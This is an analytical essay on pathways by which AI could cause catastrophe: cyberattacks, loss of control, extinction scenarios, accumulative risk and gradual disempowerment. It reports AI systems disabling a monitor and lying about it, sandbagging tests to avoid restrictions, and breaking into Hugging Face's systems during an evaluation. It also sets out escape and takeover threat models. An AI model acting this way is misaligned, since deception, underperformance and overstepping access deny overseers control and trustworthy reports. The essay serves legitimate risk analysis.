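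AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same help. Companies also restrict who can use their strongest hacking models, as Anthropic did when it first held back Mythos. But AISI has found that the best downloadable models match the hacking ability of restricted ones released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Restricting a model therefore gives defenders a few months to repair their software. That is enough for a bank that installs updates every week, but not for a hospital that needs two years to replace the computers that run its scanners.

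The wave of attacks that this suggests had not arrived by the end of August 2026, and nobody had yet seen attackers widely exploit the newly disclosed flaws. Older trends are hard to interpret. Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, rose by 87% in one year among industrial companies, but Bengio and colleagues judge that AI probably played only a secondary part in the rise of this kind of crime. They found that, up to the end of 2025, AI had mostly made familiar attacks faster or more numerous instead of creating new kinds.

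Several things could explain why the discovery of flaws has not led to exploitation on a large scale. Most criminals may not yet have the best models, or may earn enough from stolen passwords. Defenders may be repairing flaws just in time, or attackers may already be inside many networks undetected. The next year should help decide between these explanations. If criminals can download a model as good as GPT-6 Astra in 2027 and successful attacks do not increase greatly, the case for this pathway will look much weaker.

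There is good evidence for the early steps of the cyber pathway, but it is harder to show that an attack could kill a million people. Breaking into a network kills nobody by itself. Suppose an attack closes 200 hospitals for a week, and at each one five patients a day die who would otherwise have lived. The attack would kill 7,000 people, making it one of the worst in history. At that rate, a million deaths would take almost three years, and technicians would surely get the hospitals running again before then. A longer failure of electricity or water could kill far more people, but no evidence shows that AI could keep a whole country's supply down while people worked to restore it.

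An attack on shared banking software could cause economic damage that spreads through the financial system. A cyber catastrophe is therefore credible if "catastrophe" includes economic disasters, but much less so if it means millions of deaths.

### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a loss of control that would be impossible or extremely hard to reverse. The systems must be able to undermine human control, they must tend to do so, and people must use them in settings that give them the opportunity.

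Laboratory experiments have produced parts of the first condition. When researchers told one model to reach a goal "at all costs", it disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what it had done. Some models scored lower than usual on ability tests when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour during testing is weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards. But the researchers designed these situations to bring out the behaviour, and the models often failed in simple ways or were caught.

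Two other experiments show how the second condition could arise without anyone intending it. In one, researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In the other, people rated a model's answers so that it would learn to give correct ones. The training made its answers more convincing to them but not more accurate.

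Bengio and colleagues concluded that existing systems could not cause a loss of control, partly because agents lost track of long tasks. At the end of 2025, agents could reliably finish some programming jobs that take a person about half an hour. The strongest agents now finish jobs that take a working day, which makes that reason somewhat weaker. In September 2026 Axios still repeated the conclusion, but added that some recent incidents resembled the rogue behavior people fear from agents.

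The best known of these took place in July 2026, when two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI calls the break-in an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, an AISI study by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), found that many of the properties that let people oversee advanced models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

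On one reading, these are the early steps of the pathway. Nobody told the OpenAI models to attack Hugging Face. They had a narrow goal and got round a restriction that stood in the way, roughly as people who worry about loss of control have long predicted. All three conditions were present to some degree outside a simulation. The Irish Times' *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue* (2026) describes the incident as showing the "science-fiction potential" that AI companies have warned about. If oversight is also getting harder, people may take longer to notice the next such incident.

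On the other reading, these were ordinary security failures, as Melanie Mitchell argued about OpenAI's. In AISI's own incident in 2026, agents in a hacking test took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute then paused its riskiest tests, tightened the agents' access to the internet, began to monitor tests as they ran and changed how it designs them. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its work. A company might make the same kinds of changes after an ordinary security breach. AISI could also stop its tests, which nobody could do after a real loss of control.

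The same incident can reveal both a security failure and a problem with the model's behavior. The incidents are good evidence that models will sometimes go beyond what people want in order to finish a task, but poor evidence that models seek power for its own sake, or that one could survive for long once people were trying to shut it down.

The readings lead to different predictions. If poor security was the whole problem, such incidents should become rare as companies improve it. If the models' tendencies matter more, the incidents should continue in well-protected settings and get worse as models improve. But a fall in reported incidents could mean either that models are safer or that people catch them less often. To find out which, outside testers would have to plant opportunities for misbehaviour and count how often monitors miss it, instead of relying on companies' reports.

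Loss of control meets the criterion of scale almost by definition, but of the three pathways it has the least clearly specified steps. Researchers can describe in some detail how a model might escape a test environment, but they have much less to say about how it would then gain power over governments and armies.

### From mass casualties to extinction

In 2025 a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, tried to work out how AI could kill every human being. Michael Vermeer, the scientist, describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively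 an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered.

They examined nuclear war, pathogens and changes to the climate.

| Means | Could it kill everyone? | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| All 12,000 or so nuclear warheads | Probably not | The warheads could not reach everyone or contaminate all the world's farmland |
| Several engineered pathogens | Plausibly | Some communities would isolate themselves |
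| Faster warming from carbon dioxide | No | People could move, to the poles if necessary |
| Much stronger greenhouse gases | Yes, in large enough amounts | Someone would have to make hundreds of millions of tonnes without being stopped |

So the hypothesis held up for nuclear war but looked doubtful for the other two. Vermeer concludes that extinction by AI is not absurd, but that it would be immensely hard to bring about and could not happen by accident. An AI would need to have extinction as a goal, control the physical systems that cause it, persuade people to help and to keep the plan secret, and keep running after the people who maintained it were gone. The team thinks a plan lacking any one of these would fail.

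Even a terrible pandemic would fall far short of causing extinction. A disease that infected everyone and killed 99.99% of them would leave about 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. To leave only 5,000 survivors out of eight billion, the disease would have to kill 99.99994% of people. It would also have to reach remote islands and research stations whose inhabitants had isolated themselves after hearing of the outbreak.

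If AI helps a novice make a contagious virus, the result could be catastrophic even if the AI has none of the four abilities on Vermeer's list, because the novice supplies the goal and the virus spreads by itself. A cyberattack might help an AI take over the physical systems it needed, but is not a way of killing everyone. Only the loss-of-control pathway comes close to what the RAND team describes, and its later steps have the least evidence.

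*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a LessWrong forum reply to the study, objects that this gets the order of events wrong. It argues that an AI which had already taken lasting control of humanity would not need a perfect weapon. It could order some people to kill others, as governments have done in past genocides. Isolated communities would offer little protection, since the AI could look for them for centuries.

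The objection correctly shows that extinction would be much easier after a complete and permanent loss of control. The obstacles the RAND team identified matter most to an AI that has to strike before people can respond. But the whole danger then depends on the AI first gaining that control, and a clever plan for what it might do afterwards is not evidence that it could gain control.

Vermeer doesn't think the possibility of extinction justifies stopping AI development, because people would lose benefits they care about to avoid something very uncertain. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the strongest greenhouse gases and better surveillance for pandemics, which would reduce the danger from human attackers too. He also supports AI safety research and thinks even people who reject the extinction argument should support it, because the same precautions can prevent smaller and more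 likely harms.

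## Whether immediate harms can add up to catastrophe

People would probably recognise a pandemic, a wave of cyberattacks or an AI takeover as a disaster while it was happening. Some researchers think an existential catastrophe could also come from harms that look bearable one at a time, such as deepfakes, job losses and intrusive surveillance. If they are right, reducing these harms also reduces existential risk, and there is less need to choose between the two goals.

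### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) is the main statement of the idea that immediate harms can add up to catastrophe. Kasirzadeh uses the term "decisive hypothesis" for the conventional view that AI would cause an existential catastrophe through an abrupt, large-scale event. She quotes Toby Ord, who takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" rather than a series of events that are bad in total.

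The usual illustration is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It kills people so they cannot switch it off, and turns everything within reach into paperclips. The story relies on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, however silly. It also relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that most goals give a system a reason to protect itself and acquire resources.

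Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and interact for years. They wear down a society's ability to recover, until an event it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which no single emission matters much.

Ord's definition of catastrophe includes permanent collapse and irreversible dystopia as well as extinction, so a catastrophe could happen slowly. A totalitarian regime could take fifty years to make itself permanent, an outcome Ord called a "world in chains" in a 2019 talk. The two hypotheses therefore share a definition of catastrophe but differ in how one would come about.

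### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040 that she calls "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

At first the harms are separate. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda make sensible public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into networked fridges and mirrors, first to steal identities and later to attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens, who start to censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth.

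Then the harms start to make one another worse. People resist surveillance, so governments increase it. Companies resist the taxes that would pay for a basic income, so the unemployed stay poor, angry and receptive to propaganda. By the end of this stage, institutions are weak, many people no longer believe what officials tell them, and the world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one that have little practice working together.

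The shock is an AI-driven cyberattack that cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Governments are too busy with problems at home to coordinate, regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation may never recover.

The order of events is clear, but the shock is badly chosen. Kasirzadeh argues that a "modest perturbation" could bring down a fragile society, but a blackout across three continents would be a catastrophe even in a healthy one. The scenario also includes private laboratories using AI to develop deadlier pathogens, which is not a minor harm. A three-day failure of one country's payment network would be a better example. In a country that trusts its banks, it would cause queues and angry headlines, but in the scenario's 2040 it might start a bank run that nobody could stop.

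The last step also has little support. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly Covid disrupted economies everywhere. Covid is good evidence that disruption spreads, but most of those economies recovered within a few years, so it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent.

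### A toy model

A toy model with invented numbers shows how the hypothesis works. Give a society's institutions a capacity of 100, and assume that they fail if it drops to 40. Each year,

new capacity = old capacity − harm + repair

If AI's harms remove 8 points of capacity a year and repairs such as new laws, better security and retraining restore 3, capacity falls by 5 points a year. Starting from 100, it reaches 40 after 12 years.

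| Harm per year | Repair per year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | Failure after 12 years |
| 5 | 3 | Failure after 30 years |
| 8 | 8 | No failure |
| 8, plus 0.1 for every point already lost | 3 | Failure in the ninth year |

The last row represents harms that feed one another. No new kind of harm appears, but failure comes about three years sooner.

A sudden shock that removes 30 points at the start leaves capacity at 70, and the institutions survive. In the first version of the model, capacity has already fallen to 70 after six years, so the same shock takes it to 40 and the institutions fail. If a regulator cuts the yearly harm from 8 to 5, the institutions remain able to survive such a shock for almost 15 years, and the regulator has reduced the risk of collapse without needing a theory of superintelligence.

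This is why Kasirzadeh thinks it is a mistake to treat social harms and existential risk as separate subjects. As an example, she cites Hinton telling CNN in 2023 that Timnit Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. She wants separate bodies to monitor different sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI.

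But the hypothesis does not support putting every immediate harm first. Kasirzadeh accepts that not all social harms have existential implications, and in the toy model a harm matters only if it reduces capacity. The police wronged Randal Reid gravely when they jailed him over a false match, but his arrest probably did not make American institutions more fragile. Thousands of such arrests might do so if whole neighbourhoods stopped reporting crimes. Someone who cared only about collapse would protect power grids and elections before dealing with most false arrests. That order of priorities conflicts with Buolamwini's argument, which is about what people are owed.

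The hypothesis also weakens the argument that people would have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to criticise a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, arguing that it should include more of the ways an existential threat could arise. For instance, switching off one rogue machine would not stop ten thousand ordinary ones from each doing a little damage.

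### Losing influence without a crash

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow catastrophe that needs no final shock. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
2. AI will replace much of that work, because companies and countries that refuse to use it will lose to those that do.
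3. The systems will then have less reason to serve people, and people will have less power to make them.
4. Losses of influence in one system will cause losses in the others.
5. People could end up permanently unable to influence their future, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

The economic case starts from the fact that workers have received about 60% of America's national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People matter as customers mainly because they earn wages. If those wages disappear, companies have less reason to make what people need.

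States depend on people for taxes, and for soldiers and police who may refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to "rentier states", which are funded by income such as oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens.

Ideas that destroyed the communities holding them have tended to die out with those communities, but AI systems could preserve such ideas without human believers. A small early case is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted its conversations online, where they became training data, and later models from other companies could adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

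Kulveit and colleagues separate relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. They also explain that taxing AI to pay everyone an income, an obvious remedy, could backfire because people would stop relying on employers and become completely dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

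| | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | One extremely powerful AI | Many AI systems that do damage | Many AI systems that may work as intended |
| What goes wrong | The AI overpowers people | Society becomes too fragile to recover | Institutions stop needing people |
| How it ends | Sudden disaster | A shock, then collapse | No collapse needed, and the economy may boom |

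In the toy model, gradual disempowerment would be a fall in the rate of repair. Capacity now stands for people's influence over their institutions. Harm stays at 8 a year, while repair starts at 8 and falls by 1 each year until it reaches zero. Influence drops to 40 after 12 years, as capacity did in the original version. But people would have much less warning, because influence is still 94 after four years, when capacity in the original had already fallen to 80.

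### Who would lose power?

The most detailed criticism is *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum. It argues that the convincing versions of the story either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding all the power. People own the companies and the computers, so if wages vanish, the income goes to the owners. Even if AI systems earned money themselves, governments could tax it at more than 50%. The author also doubts that Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would lose control if honest AI advisers were warning them about it. The author guesses that if researchers solve alignment, the disempowerment of everyone is a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

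Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this. They cite the English landed aristocracy, which owned a great deal at the start of the Industrial Revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. A ruler can also keep formal authority without real power. British officials collect taxes in the king's name, but he doesn't decide how to spend them. But the royal example supports the critic in one respect, because English kings did not lose their power quietly, and Charles I was executed after losing a civil war.

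The critic is probably right that a small elite would be the last to lose control, and could coordinate to keep it. But this changes who is to blame more than how bad the result would be. If the elite's power became permanent, everyone else would live in what Ord calls a "world in chains", which is an existential catastrophe by his definition.

A separate objection in the same notes is that handing decisions to AI might be good for people, if the AI is aligned and makes better decisions than they do. Another is that most of the work can wait, because a slow problem leaves time to respond with the help of better AI than exists today. The second objection is strong if people can see the decline early and still have the power to reverse it.

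### Thresholds and tests

Nobody yet knows what threshold in a real society would correspond to the 40 in the toy model. Kasirzadeh suggests looking for critical thresholds with risk assessments, historical precedents, expert opinion and constant monitoring, but leaves setting them to later work. To the objection that her hypothesis is too complex to use, she replies that the world is complex and that computer simulations could refine the idea. That is a fair defence of the research, but it gives no reason to believe the hypothesis, since the results of a simulation with invented thresholds would only reflect the assumptions behind it.

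Kulveit and colleagues are more concrete, and propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, the proportion of popular films and writing that people create, and the complexity of laws. But they list the tipping points as an open question. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not detect the loss of control until they have given up their authority, and calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment even within military AI.

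*Who's in Charge?* (2026) begins to measure disempowerment in individuals by studying people's real use of language models. It links individual disempowerment to wider harm through a conjecture that teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work reflects human values less well. Data on individual users cannot show whether this is happening across a whole economy.

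Evidence could count against both accounts if their supporters commit to a prediction. If AI does half of a country's office work by 2035 and workers still receive about 60% of national income, the economic step in gradual disempowerment will look doubtful. Researchers could test accumulative risk by comparing how long similar countries take to recover from power cuts or bank failures. If the countries with the most AI-driven fraud, propaganda and surveillance recover as fast as the rest, these harms are probably not wearing down their institutions.

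The researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, has made an unusually definite forecast. He sees a 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand control to human-level AI in a way that ends in extinction, and he puts most of that chance between 2030 and 2040. Without such dates, a supporter can always say that the threshold is a little further off, so the idea fails the requirement that some observation should count against a catastrophic pathway.

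### Do societies recover?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts describe a society sliding towards disaster without a fight, with feedback that makes things worse but none that makes things better. In England, textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–12 and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike partly to win rules on AI. Countries also differ, and the European Union's stronger protection for workers may soften the shock of job losses.

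If the toy model keeps its 8 points of harm and 3 of repair, but repair grows by 0.1 for every point of capacity already lost, as voters and unions react, the decline slows and capacity settles at 50. These harms alone then never cause the institutions to fail, though a sudden shock of 10 points still would. Real societies may behave like this or like the version in which harms worsen one another, depending on which reaction is stronger, and nobody has measured either.

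Jedlička slightly overstates the case against Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries and argues that they become weaker over time. The historical record is also less reassuring than it seems. The machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and Jedlička warns of survivorship bias, since the people who ask whether societies usually recover live in societies that did.

Past recoveries are better evidence against accumulative risk than against gradual disempowerment. Strikes worked because employers needed workers, and revolutions worked when soldiers refused to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove these sources of power. They also expect cautious countries to fall behind their competitors, so that the strongest economies might be those where people have the least say. If they are right, two centuries of successful protest are weak evidence about what would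 happen in a world where nobody's labour is needed.

### How far "existential" stretches

If any harm that might contribute to a collapse is an existential risk, the term covers nearly everything, including spam. Applying the term to the whole pathway to collapse, and not to each harm along it, avoids this problem. A deepfake that ruins a schoolgirl's year is a grave wrong but not an existential risk, just as one lorry's exhaust is not a climate catastrophe.

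*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts the disempowerment of surviving humans as permanent only if they have lost meaningful influence and will never again have a realistic way to regain it. A country that lets AI draft all its laws would not meet this condition if it could vote next year to stop. Kasirzadeh offers a weaker version of her hypothesis, in which the harms add up to a catastrophe that people could recover from. The evidence fits this version better because her scenario does not show that recovery would be impossible.

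Relative disempowerment is the hardest case. Kulveit and colleagues consider it an enormous loss of human potential even if people live as well as they do now. Someone who cares mainly about comfort and health could disagree, and no measurement would settle the matter. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that assessing such a loss involves a judgement about which kinds of influence matter.

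### The fit with systemic risk

Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario fits the strict sense of systemic risk well. Power grids and financial markets are systems with definite functions, and in the scenario failure spreads from one to the other and both stop working. The scenario also meets all four of the looser criteria she later drew up with Hacker and Edwards: scale, collective harm, irreversibility and complexity. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes gradual loss of control as an unintended process involving many agents, in which dependence on AI leads to "structural and systemic weakness".

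Decisive scenarios fit the definition of systemic risk less well, because their failures don't always spread through links between systems. If an AI seized the power stations, then the banks and then the army, all of them would stop serving people. But the AI would cause each failure directly, like a burglar robbing four banks in a row, whereas in a bank run failure can spread from one bank to the next. Some decisive scenarios do meet the definition. A contagious virus spreads from person to person, and an AI could disable many systems at once through software they share.

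The accumulative account is weakest when it treats "civilisation" as the system, because almost anything can then count as part of the system and almost any problem as a failure of it. The account is more useful when applied to a specific system, such as when a regulator asks whether fraud and propaganda are making a particular payment network more likely to suffer a run.

Gradual disempowerment counts as a systemic risk only under one view of what an economy or a state is for. The economy has failed if its purpose is to provide what people want, even though it may be producing goods better than ever.

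The AI Act's definition would miss much of this, because accumulated harms can come from hundreds of older and smaller models.
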